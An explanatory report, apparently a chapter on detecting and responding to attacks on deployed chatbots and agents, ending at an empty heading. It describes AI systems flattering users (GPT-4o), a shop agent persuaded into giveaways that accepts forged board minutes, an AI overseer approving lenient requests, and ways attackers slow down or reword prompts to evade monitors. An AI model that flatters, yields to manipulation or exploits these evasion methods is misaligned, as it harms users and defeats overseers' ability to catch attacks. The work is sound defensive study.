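In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Although the cause was a faulty update rather than an attack, the case is useful evidence about warning signals because the measured ones were misleading.

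OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Release is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff monitor early use and user feedback |
| Late Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

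OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later described that as "the wrong call". None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

User approval was an especially poor signal for this fault, because many people enjoy flattery. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. A change detector can only detect changes in what the operator counts, so a CUSUM test on thumbs-down ratings might have shown no change, or even an improvement.

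The testers' unease was the earliest warning, but it was vague, and staff probably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI could have followed it up without delaying the release for long. It still had the previous version, so staff could have asked both versions the same personal questions and compared the answers within hours. Once they knew what to look for, they could have started counting how often it occurred.

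OpenAI made a quick change to the model's instructions about three days after the release began and completed the rollback, a fuller repair, after about five. This was a sensible order. It has not explained which signal convinced it by Sunday that something was wrong. It has promised to let testers' judgements block a release even when the measurements look good, which is reasonable but will also delay some good updates.

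### Live traffic breaks the textbook assumptions

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring a live model as change detection, and points out that the data may depend on earlier interactions and keep shifting after a change. For example, one stubborn user can produce 17 flags in an afternoon, and the test in the worked example would treat them as 17 separate pieces of evidence. Counting each account at most once a day would prevent this, but would make the test slower to notice a small group of persistent attackers.

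The normal rate of flags also changes, and may rise during an election or after a change to the product. An operator can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. When it releases an update, it can also keep a small share of users on the old version. If flags rise only among users of the new version, the update is the likely cause. If the baseline adjusts automatically, attackers can increase abuse slowly enough that the system treats it as normal.

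*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) studies a simpler alarm, which goes off when an external model's score for an individual output passes a threshold. Because nobody can label live outputs as safe or unsafe fast enough, the operator sets the threshold in advance to limit either false alarms or missed detections. Guaranteed limits of this kind generally depend on live traffic resembling the examples used to set the threshold, so they are weakest against a new type of attack.

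*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Persist-3, a system that examines a stream of attack prompts and tests whether any known jailbreak method explains them. For each prompt, it calculates how unusual the model's internal signals would be for each known method. It averages these scores over the last ten prompts and picks the known method that fits best. If even that method fits badly for three steps in a row, the system raises an alarm.

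Qian and colleagues required the threshold to be crossed three steps in a row because known methods tended to cross it at isolated steps, while new ones crossed it repeatedly. The system uses only the 12 most recent prompts, so an earlier attack soon stops affecting the result. Another version, which accumulated evidence over the whole history, detected 65% of the new methods, compared with 46% for the 12-prompt version. With either version added, an existing filter escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the originally successful jailbreaks before the model replied.

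Both versions missed at least a third of the new methods, even though the test conditions favoured them. The test streams contained only attack prompts, and the theory assumes these prompts come from one method at a time. On a public chatbot, prompts from many attackers arrive mixed with ordinary questions. An operator would first have to separate the prompts, perhaps by clustering them, and detection rates would probably be lower.

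### Attackers who spread out or slow down

Some attacks involve enough requests to reveal a pattern. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies and colleagues (2026) built an automated attack that tries many variations to get past a classifier. One of their jailbreaks took 660,000 queries to develop. They suggest that monitoring across batches of requests may detect such an attack because it sets off so many flags, and they write that on many services those flags would lead to bans.

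*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is less optimistic about batch monitoring, concluding from published reports that existing systems probably detect attacks only in hindsight. Attackers use many accounts in different places, which makes it hard for the operator to link their requests. Anthropic detected one of the three campaigns against it while it was still running, but that campaign reached over 13 million exchanges. Attackers also replace banned accounts, and one network mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers.

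Linking accounts matters more for deciding whom to ban than for noticing the attack. 660,000 queries spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 28 per account, which would look unremarkable. The total number of flags across the deployment would still rise if they arrived quickly enough, and the operator could apply a stricter filter before knowing which accounts were involved.

An attacker who knows about the test can avoid a quick alarm only by slowing down a lot. In the worked example, the total climbs steadily only when flags exceed about 0.25% of conversations, but a chance run of flags can still push it to the threshold at lower rates. On a service with a million conversations a day, 1,500 extra flags a day would set off the alarm in less than an hour on average, while 100 extra flags a day would take about seven months on average. If classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries,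 a group sending them at the slower pace would need about nine years, so the test would have made the attack impractical.

The operator can run a second, more sensitive total beside the main one. If it designs this total for an attack rate of 0.2% and keeps the same h, detection takes about 36,000 conversations and 71 flags. That is slow for a small service but takes less than an hour on one with a million conversations a day.

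### When the classifier misses the attack

A CUSUM test depends on flags becoming more frequent when an attack begins. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested what happens when they do not. Its attacks used role-play and polite messages that each looked harmless, and a CUSUM monitor checked every conversation after each turn. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those and in 15% of the others, so it did slightly worse than a random alarm.

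That monitor worked within single conversations, but a deployment-wide total has the same weakness. Suppose a classifier catches only 12% of the harmful outputs in a new attack. The flagged rate would reach 0.5% only if about 3.3% of conversations were harmful. By the seventeenth flag, users would have received about 110 harmful outputs. A smaller attack could do more harm because the test would take longer to detect it. If the flagged rate rose only to 0.2%, users would have received about 1,500 harmful outputs before the alarm.

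The best protection is to check a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. If 3.3% of those conversations were harmful, a sample of 90 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A person or a slower, stronger model could check that many every hour. Rare harms need much larger samples, so this works better for detecting a craze like the one on Grok than for detecting occasional weapons instructions.

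The same weakness makes it hard to know whether a repair has worked. Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each stage of a fix, because one successful test proves little when a model's answers vary. It also calls lists of blocked phrases a losing long-term strategy, since attackers adapt. In the worked example, about 1,900 conversations with flags at the normal rate would give 100-to-1 evidence that the flag rate had returned to 0.1% rather than stayed at 0.5%. But flags also fall when attackers switch to wording that the classifier misses. While monitoring, staff should keep sampling unflagged conversations and reading the forum where the attack began, because people often boast there about new methods they find.

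## Handing control to a human

Detectors flag many innocent conversations, so operators often want a person to review the conversation before they suspend an account. That person may then take over and reply in the AI's place. If the problem is more widespread, someone may have to take control of the whole system. On a busy service, staff can't do either fast enough to stop the first harmful replies, so software has to pause the AI before a person steps in.

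### What a takeover needs

An alert has to reach someone who is free and has the authority to act. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes rules for software that people and AI agents share. When an agent finds conflicting evidence or reaches the limit of its authority, it can decline to answer, and the software passes the case to a suitable person or group. At the end of a shift, a worker hands open cases to a colleague, who has to accept them, so every case has an owner.

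For smaller doubts, the agent can ask a person to choose from a list of answers, with a default that applies if nobody replies in time. The agent might do this when a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one. The default matters more during an attack, because staff are busy and attackers can keep them busy by setting off alarms. The default should therefore be to refuse or delay anything that is hard to undo.

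The person also needs a readable history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on the original task word for word, its progress and failures, the reason for the alert, a saved copy of its state, and a suggested next step. Some of this is unreliable when the AI writing it has been manipulated, and the suggested next step may be what the attacker wants. Resuming from the saved state also restores the messages that misled the AI. The person therefore needs the raw transcript too, and should restart the task from a point before the manipulation began.

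*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds that the system should tell the user about the transfer and give a reason. Innocent users deserve an explanation, but a precise one would also show an attacker which signal to avoid. It is probably enough to say that a member of staff will continue the conversation.

The AI also has to stop talking to the user until the person taking over has read the conversation. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test of whether a customer-service agent has really connected someone with a human. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts, but giving out a phone number does not. A ticket is enough for a lost parcel, but it doesn't stop manipulation, because the AI may keep talking to the user until somebody reads the ticket.

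Taking over one conversation doesn't stop the next user from trying the same trick on the AI in another. Having people replace the AI in every conversation is rarely possible. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, actively spend an average of 248 seconds on each chat. At that rate, a million chats would take about 69,000 hours, or 8,600 eight-hour shifts. Alibaba had about 38,000 such workers in 2024, but few operators have nearly that many. Taking charge of a large system therefore usually means restricting or stopping it, which only some staff have the authority to do.

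### When a chatbot should transfer a customer

Early research on handoffs aimed to help dissatisfied customers. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected 7,500 customer-service conversations from Taobao, and experts marked each message at which a human should have stepped in. The signs were a request for a human, an unsatisfactory answer, negative emotion, and repetition by either side. The researchers' software found these messages with an F1 score of 67% to 69%. F1 combines the share of marked messages that the software found with the share of its alerts that were correct.

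They also proposed a score that gives partial credit for a near miss. A transfer that comes Δ messages away from the right one earns

exp(−Δ² / (2T²(1 ± λ)))

where T is the tolerance in messages, and the sign is plus for an early transfer and minus for a late one. With T = 1 and λ = 0.5, a transfer one message early scores 0.72 and one message late scores 0.37. The operator chooses λ because early transfers please customers but use up staff time. An operator worried about dangerous outputs should set it high.

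*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study that used more than 13,000 conversations, found that customers tended to give lower ratings when the need for a human arose late in the conversation. The delay may have annoyed them, but people also tend to give a low rating when a conversation ends badly, whatever happened before.

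Newer systems take more of the conversation into account. The one in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) tracks requests for clarification and for a human, then uses fixed rules to decide whether to transfer the customer. The record resets when the situation being discussed changes, so an attacker could clear it by changing the subject. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that more than 90% of its agent's transfers were correct, and that the agent made more than 90% of the transfers it should have. The share of correct transfers would fall sharply on a service where few customers need a human.

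Handoff rules are mostly designed to catch customers who are not getting what they want. A successful manipulator has no reason to complain or ask for a human, so these rules alone would miss him. Operators also need detectors built for manipulation.

### Early and late takeovers at Alibaba

The best evidence on how well takeovers work comes from an experiment Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. One group handled every chat themselves, while the other supervised an AI that handled the simplest ones. Software alerted the supervisors when a request went beyond the AI's abilities or a customer sounded frustrated. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative, and once they took over, they had to finish the chat.

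Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones that workers in the first group had handled alone.

| Reason for takeover | Share of AI chats | Change in length | Customers who came back within a week | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert about a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | Up 6 percentage points | −0.93 |
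| Worker's own decision | 12% | +10% | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper reports the changes in length as 19%, 41%, 10% and −65%. These are differences in logarithms, and the table shows them as ordinary percentages.

Frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, and workers sent fewer messages after them (8.9 on average) than after alerts about the AI's abilities (10.0). Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these customers could no longer be helped, and conclude that people should step in earlier.

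Some of the difference probably arises because the frustration group contains only customers who became upset, whereas the matched chats began similarly but included customers who stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would have given a low rating whoever handled the chat. Alibaba also did not randomise the timing of takeovers, so the experiment is better evidence about adding a supervised AI than about stepping in early.

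Supervisors took over 12% of the AI's chats before any alert, but they typically had only about three chats open at once, and only about 6% of all chats were simple enough for the AI to handle. Someone supervising hundreds of AI conversations would notice much less.

### Why the automatic pause comes first

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 0.1% are manipulated. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

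| Type of conversation | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 1,000 | 900 |
| Innocent | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are real. Reviewing every alert, at three minutes each, takes about 545 hours, or 68 eight-hour shifts. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, so it could have reviewed 320 to 480 alerts a day, less than 5% of the total.

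Alerts also have to wait until someone is free. Over 24 hours, these alerts would keep an average of 22.7 people busy at any moment. If 23 people are on duty and alerts arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine minutes. With 26 people, the wait would fall to about 20 seconds. An attack triggers alerts in bursts, so the operator would need even more staff.

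A three-minute review is too slow even without a queue. The average Taobao chat has about seven exchanges in 462 seconds, or one every 64 seconds, so a conversation at that pace goes through almost three exchanges during the review. *SafeDream*'s warning came only about one exchange before the harmful reply.

Software therefore has to hold the next reply before a person reviews the alert. But if a person had to review every alert, nearly 10,000 innocent users a day would wait at least three minutes for a reply. If a second automatic check clears 99% of innocent conversations and keeps 90% of attacks, as in the earlier example, staff have about 910 alerts left to review, of which 89% are real attacks. Reviewing them takes about 46 hours, or six shifts. But the second check also wrongly releases 90 manipulated conversations, in addition to the 100 that the detector missed.

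A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of the same model may well be fooled by the same story, as happened in a newsroom in 2025.

### DPD's chatbot, January 2024

On 18 January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a British customer of the delivery company DPD, posted on X about his conversation with its chatbot. After it failed to help him find a missing parcel, he asked it for a poem criticising DPD and got it to swear. TechInformed reports that his post received more than 25,000 likes.

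DPD blamed an error after a system update, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the AI component was "immediately disabled". The statement doesn't say when, so outsiders can't tell how long DPD took to disable it. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that the company switched off only part of the chatbot. DPD already had human customer service alongside the AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, so customers could still contact a person.

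A swearing chatbot is mostly harmless, but DPD had little reason to keep it running once the company knew it would swear on request. University of Sydney (2026) blames the incident on inadequate oversight before launch. Better handoff rules might also have prevented it. Before he asked for the poem, Beauchamp was a frustrated customer with an unanswered question, and *Time to Transfer* would bring in a human at that point.

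### An AI shopkeeper in a newsroom, 2025

Testing can be a reason to leave a manipulated system running. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that develops AI-run businesses, put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, where employees tried to trick it. When the employees lost interest, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes this as a chance to test Claudius in "an adversarial environment we didn't control".

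The columnist Joanna Stern hosted the shop from mid-November 2025 and described it in an article that To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists could message Claudius. Katherine Long, one of the journalists, persuaded it in more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. A reviewer with three minutes to read that conversation would have had just over a second per message. Another journalist cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which staff received for free.

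After a week, the shop got a newer version of Claudius and a second AI, Seymour Cash, as its boss. Long then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Claudius reported them to Cash as an apparent fraud, but after some discussion Cash accepted them, and everything in the shop was free again.

Claudius's alert was correct, but it went to another AI, Cash, instead of a person who could have checked with the supposed board members. Anthropic found that Cash, which used the same underlying model, shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. In Anthropic's own shops, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

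In one of Anthropic's shops, Claudius became confused during a vote on what to call the AI boss and announced that an employee had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the experiment took back control and gave the job to the AI, Cash, correcting the system as a whole without closing the shop.

In the newsroom, several limits kept the loss small. Claudius started with $1,000. Stern had to approve the first version's purchases, and the second version could place orders of up to $80 without approval. People received the deliveries and stocked the shelves, the customers were colleagues taking part in a test, and the experiment ended after three weeks.

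Requiring Stern's approval did not stop the PlayStation purchase, presumably because she was willing to see what happened. The $1,000 limit was not firm either. Claudius was at one point more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. The $80 limit would have blocked the PlayStation, but twelve orders of $80 would still have used up almost all the money. An operator needs a firm cap on total spending as well as on each order.

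Limits built into an agent's tools are stronger than instructions because they still apply after someone has persuaded the agent to ignore its rules. In the first office shop, for example, Anthropic gave the agent, Claudius, an email tool that could not send real emails.

Wilkins calls the newsroom shop a disaster in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. The shop did fail as a business, but it was an inexpensive test. It gave Anthropic and Andon Labs a possible explanation for the failures, which was that Claudius, the AI running the shop, lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up. The parcel company DPD would have learned much less by letting its chatbot keep swearing at customers.

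Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to a café and a retail store, which involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Letting a manipulated agent keep running there would be much harder to justify, because some of those people may not have agreed to take part in a test, and a spending cap would not protect them from a broken contract or an unsafe instruction.

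## Severity scales, response plans and legal deadlines

When Anthropic and the US government fell out over Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The industry has since drafted two scales, but both cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Operators still have to decide in their own response plans what to do at each severity level and how quickly. A few laws constrain those plans, mostly by setting deadlines for reporting an incident rather than for stopping it.

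### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). SecurityBrief UK covered the first draft three days later. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

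Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | No further than existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
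| Ease of weaponisation: how much work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter is keeping | Already public |

Capability gain is worth up to 4 points. It concerns skill at hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if the model produces many false leads, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the useful results.

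The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The grader may raise this level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a weakness that will take a long time to repair, or a single output so dangerous that it requires a response even though the technique is narrow.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could have would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

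This moving baseline makes sense for measuring the extra harm from one jailbreak. A jailbreak of the most capable model therefore scores highest soon after release and lower as competitors catch up. But if five companies sell models that attackers can jailbreak for the same purpose, each company can score its own failure as zero because attackers could use the other four, and no company's score reflects the combined risk to the public.

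### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

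The grader scores each of the Forum's four criteria from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The grader then combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical.

A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. For example, a jailbroken model that can flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. A 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important criterion and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the score.

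A technique scores 0 for scope if it works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it. To score 3, it must work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 0 for deployment if an expert must steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can use it to start an automated attack. It scores 0 for discovery if finding it takes privileged access, special equipment or a lot of money, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

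According to the Forum, a score of 0 means that the company should handle the jailbreak through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful, since an operator could otherwise read the 0 as permission to do nothing.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

Amazon's method for getting Fable 5 to find software flaws is a good test of both scales because people who knew the details disagreed sharply about it. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in late June that the method's exact severity was still contested. The scores below are estimates based on the public record and the Forum's criteria.

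| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | 0 on the examples shown |
| Capability scope | The method found several flaws and produced one exploit | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | The researchers needed several manual steps | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Security researchers found it within days of release, but reported it privately | 1 |

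The last three scores could each be a point higher or lower without changing the result. With a capability gain of 0, the finding gets the lowest rating on the Forum's scale and CJS-0 on Anthropic's.

The final rating depends mainly on whether to grade what the method produced in Amazon's tests or what it might produce on harder targets. The government feared that the method could unlock hacking at the level of Mythos 5. If that were true, capability gain would be 3 on the Forum's scale and perhaps 4 on Anthropic's, and a low final rating would be hard to defend. A test on difficult software could have settled the question, but neither side published one. On 12 June, the two scales would have helped Anthropic and the government describe their disagreement more clearly, but would not have resolved it.

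A single score also hides how uncertain the grader is. Suppose each CJS level is five times as serious as the one below, so that CJS-1 counts as 1 and CJS-4 as 125. A finding with a 95% chance of being CJS-0 and a 5% chance of being CJS-4 then has an average seriousness of 6.25, which is higher than the 5 for a finding that is definitely CJS-2. A company that reported only the most likely level would call this finding informational. The company would do better to report the highest plausible level too, and to act on that level until someone has done the missing tests.

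### Companies grading their own failures

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a severity scale will lack credibility if it is run by the companies whose models it grades. It proposes moving the work to an independent organisation such as OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for all kinds of AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he isn't neutral about who should do the work, but his objection to company-run scales holds whichever independent organisation takes over.

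In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do the same things. A few weeks later, it proposed a scale on which that fact alone gives a score of zero. The rule may well be right, but under it Anthropic had done nothing seriously wrong.

Anthropic can reply that its graders are not allowed to lower a provisional level, that it published the draft for criticism, and that it listens to outsiders through a programme where researchers submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also has a practical defence, since measuring capability gain properly means comparing the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. Usually only the developer has that version, so a purely external grader would be guessing.

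These replies have limits. The ban on lowering a level does not cover the four scores that produce it, so a company can still reach CJS-0 by judging one criterion generously. A submission programme helps only if outsiders find it worth using, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that external researchers still need effective ways to report what they find. One of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If that many are easy to find, a company may score a technique as hard to discover only because it has not heard from the people who discovered it.

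A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to run the tests and for an outsider with access to the unprotected model to score the capability gain. The US government's testers at CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before its return, so this access is possible.

### Why neither scale sets a response time

Neither scale includes a deadline for responding to an incident at a given level. The history of software security gives a good reason to be cautious about filling this apparent gap with deadlines based on severity alone. Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US government agencies based their repair deadlines mainly on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA, the American cyber security agency, has now replaced this approach with a decision procedure that considers more than severity.

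A severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system does. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Another system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work.

The jailbreak scales have the same two omissions. Neither scores whether attackers are actually using the technique, and the government's case against Fable 5 lacked that evidence. An operator can supply it more easily than a traditional software company can, because the model runs on the operator's own computers and the operator can check its logs for attempts. The scales also leave out where the model is deployed, though a jailbreak that only embarrasses a customer service chatbot could be disastrous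 in an agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports that Microsoft also wants companies to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

An operator could still attach response times to the scores, provided it treats those times as starting points. It might need to contain a CJS-3 technique within the hour if the technique appears in the logs of a system with access to private files, but might have a few days for a careful repair if the researcher who found the technique has kept it secret.

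Both scales also exclude most manipulation. They would give no score to Grok's sexualised images or the insults users dictated to Tay, since neither involved hacking. Anthropic's classifiers for computer security likewise exclude fraud that uses no malware, although it can do great harm. An operator therefore needs its own severity levels for the other ways its system can hurt people.

### What a response plan settles in advance

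Some jailbreaks will get through whatever safeguards an operator uses, so operators need a plan for responding to successful attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible hostile prompt. Good safeguards still matter, and the proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they can do.

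Planning how to intervene in a released AI model goes back largely to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted computer security teams' existing cycle of preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the correction, and recovery, and they emphasized preparation most. To prepare, a developer should keep control over access to its model, make a team responsible for corrections, and make sure its business customers have accepted that it may restrict or withdraw the model. The framework does not cover models whose files anyone can download, since nobody can recall those.

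Before an incident, a plan has to settle what triggers a measure, who may order it, what users get instead, and what must be true before the service returns. The examples below illustrate this for a company that runs a public chatbot and some agents.

| Trigger | Immediate measure | Who may go further | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed set of weapon instructions | Software holds all similar replies | The duty officer may withdraw the system | Variations of the attack fail, and an outside tester agrees |
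| A sustained rise in flagged insults | Stricter filter | The duty officer may disable the feature | Flags return to normal and a random sample of unflagged replies is clean |
| A credible report of a jailbreak of unknown severity | A weaker model answers that kind of request | The head of security may restrict access to vetted customers | Hard tests show no capability gain, or a new classifier blocks the method |
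| An agent exceeds its spending or access limits | Software freezes the agent's tools | Any employee may stop the agent | A person has read the transcript and restarted the task from an earlier point |

Someone on duty should have the authority to stop the system without asking the chief executive. An employee with written authority might have switched off Grok's photo editing on 2 January 2026, though few would use that authority while the owner was joking about the pictures. It helps if the plan requires a shutdown once the trigger is met, because the employee is then following a rule instead of challenging the boss.

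Fallback service needs as much attention as shutdown. Japanese guidance from January 2026 on AI incidents warns operators against excessive suspension, a useful correction to plans that rely on shutdown for every incident. A bank's customers may lose money if its AI assistant is suspended in the middle of a transfer. An operator with a fallback ready can suspend the AI sooner, because a mistaken suspension does less harm. Operators can therefore heed this warning and still act quickly, as long as their first measure is narrow.

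When writing a response plan, operators seem most likely to forget the conditions for putting the system back online. In 2016, for example, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident. A plan can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve the return. It should also state what evidence that person needs, or the date will depend on commercial pressure.

### Response time as part of total risk

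An operator should derive its plan's deadlines from how much risk it is willing to accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this example, a hypothetical developer pays testers to break its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses a model to estimate how many people would attempt misuse at that level of effort, how many would succeed, and how much harm they would do.

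The developer repeats the risk estimate during deployment, and the estimate rises when somebody finds a jailbreak that takes less effort. The total risk then depends on how high the estimate goes and how long it stays there before the developer responds. The developer can claim that the total is acceptable only if it can respond quickly enough.

In a simplified form, with r₀ as the normal expected harm per month, r₁ as the expected harm per month while a serious jailbreak works, and T as the number of months in a year during which one does,

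yearly risk = 12·r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)·T

In an invented example, the normal risk is 1 unit a month, the risk during a serious jailbreak is 20 units a month, and the developer will accept at most 24 units a year. Normal use takes up 12 of those units. A jailbreak adds 19 units a month to the normal risk, so the remaining 12 units allow T to be 12/19 of a month, or about 19 days a year. If the developer expects two serious jailbreaks a year, it has to contain each within about nine and a half days.

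Those days are counted from when attackers can first use the technique, not from when the company learns of it. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice the GTG-1002 hackers. A developer that slow would have used up its allowance for the first jailbreak before starting to respond. It could fix this by detecting attacks sooner, or by strengthening its normal safeguards, which lowers r₀ and leaves more of the yearly total for emergencies.

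The estimate of harm is the method's weak point, because nobody has good data on how many people would try to misuse a model if it became slightly easier. A tenfold error in that number changes the permitted response time by the same factor. The method is still better than picking a deadline that sounds prompt, because outsiders can see which assumption they disagree with.

### How ready companies are

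There is little public evidence on whether companies could carry out such plans, and most of it comes from their published policies. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most powerful models, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At least eight of the 20 had therefore not kept the promise. METR had also released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for anyone to copy, so writing a policy isn't the obstacle.

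The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute found that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models became more powerful.

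Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic, the top-ranked company, to restore the pause commitments it weakened in the latest version of its safety policy and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. A vague threshold is a poor trigger because staff can argue about whether they have reached it while the harm continues.

These grades cover everything from military use to transparency, so Anthropic's C+ is weak evidence of how fast it could contain an attack. The pause commitments concern developing new models more than withdrawing live ones. They are still relevant because a company that drops a promise to pause under competitive pressure may also drop a promise to withdraw a popular product.

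Companies can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it would cover a universal jailbreak for getting weapons information but probably not a method for making Grok insult people. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the members had implemented the agreement or how much they used it.

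Almost no company publishes the results of a drill. A company could stage a mock attack, measure the hours from the first harmful output to containment, and publish the figure. That figure would be better evidence of readiness than another policy document.

### Legal duties to intervene

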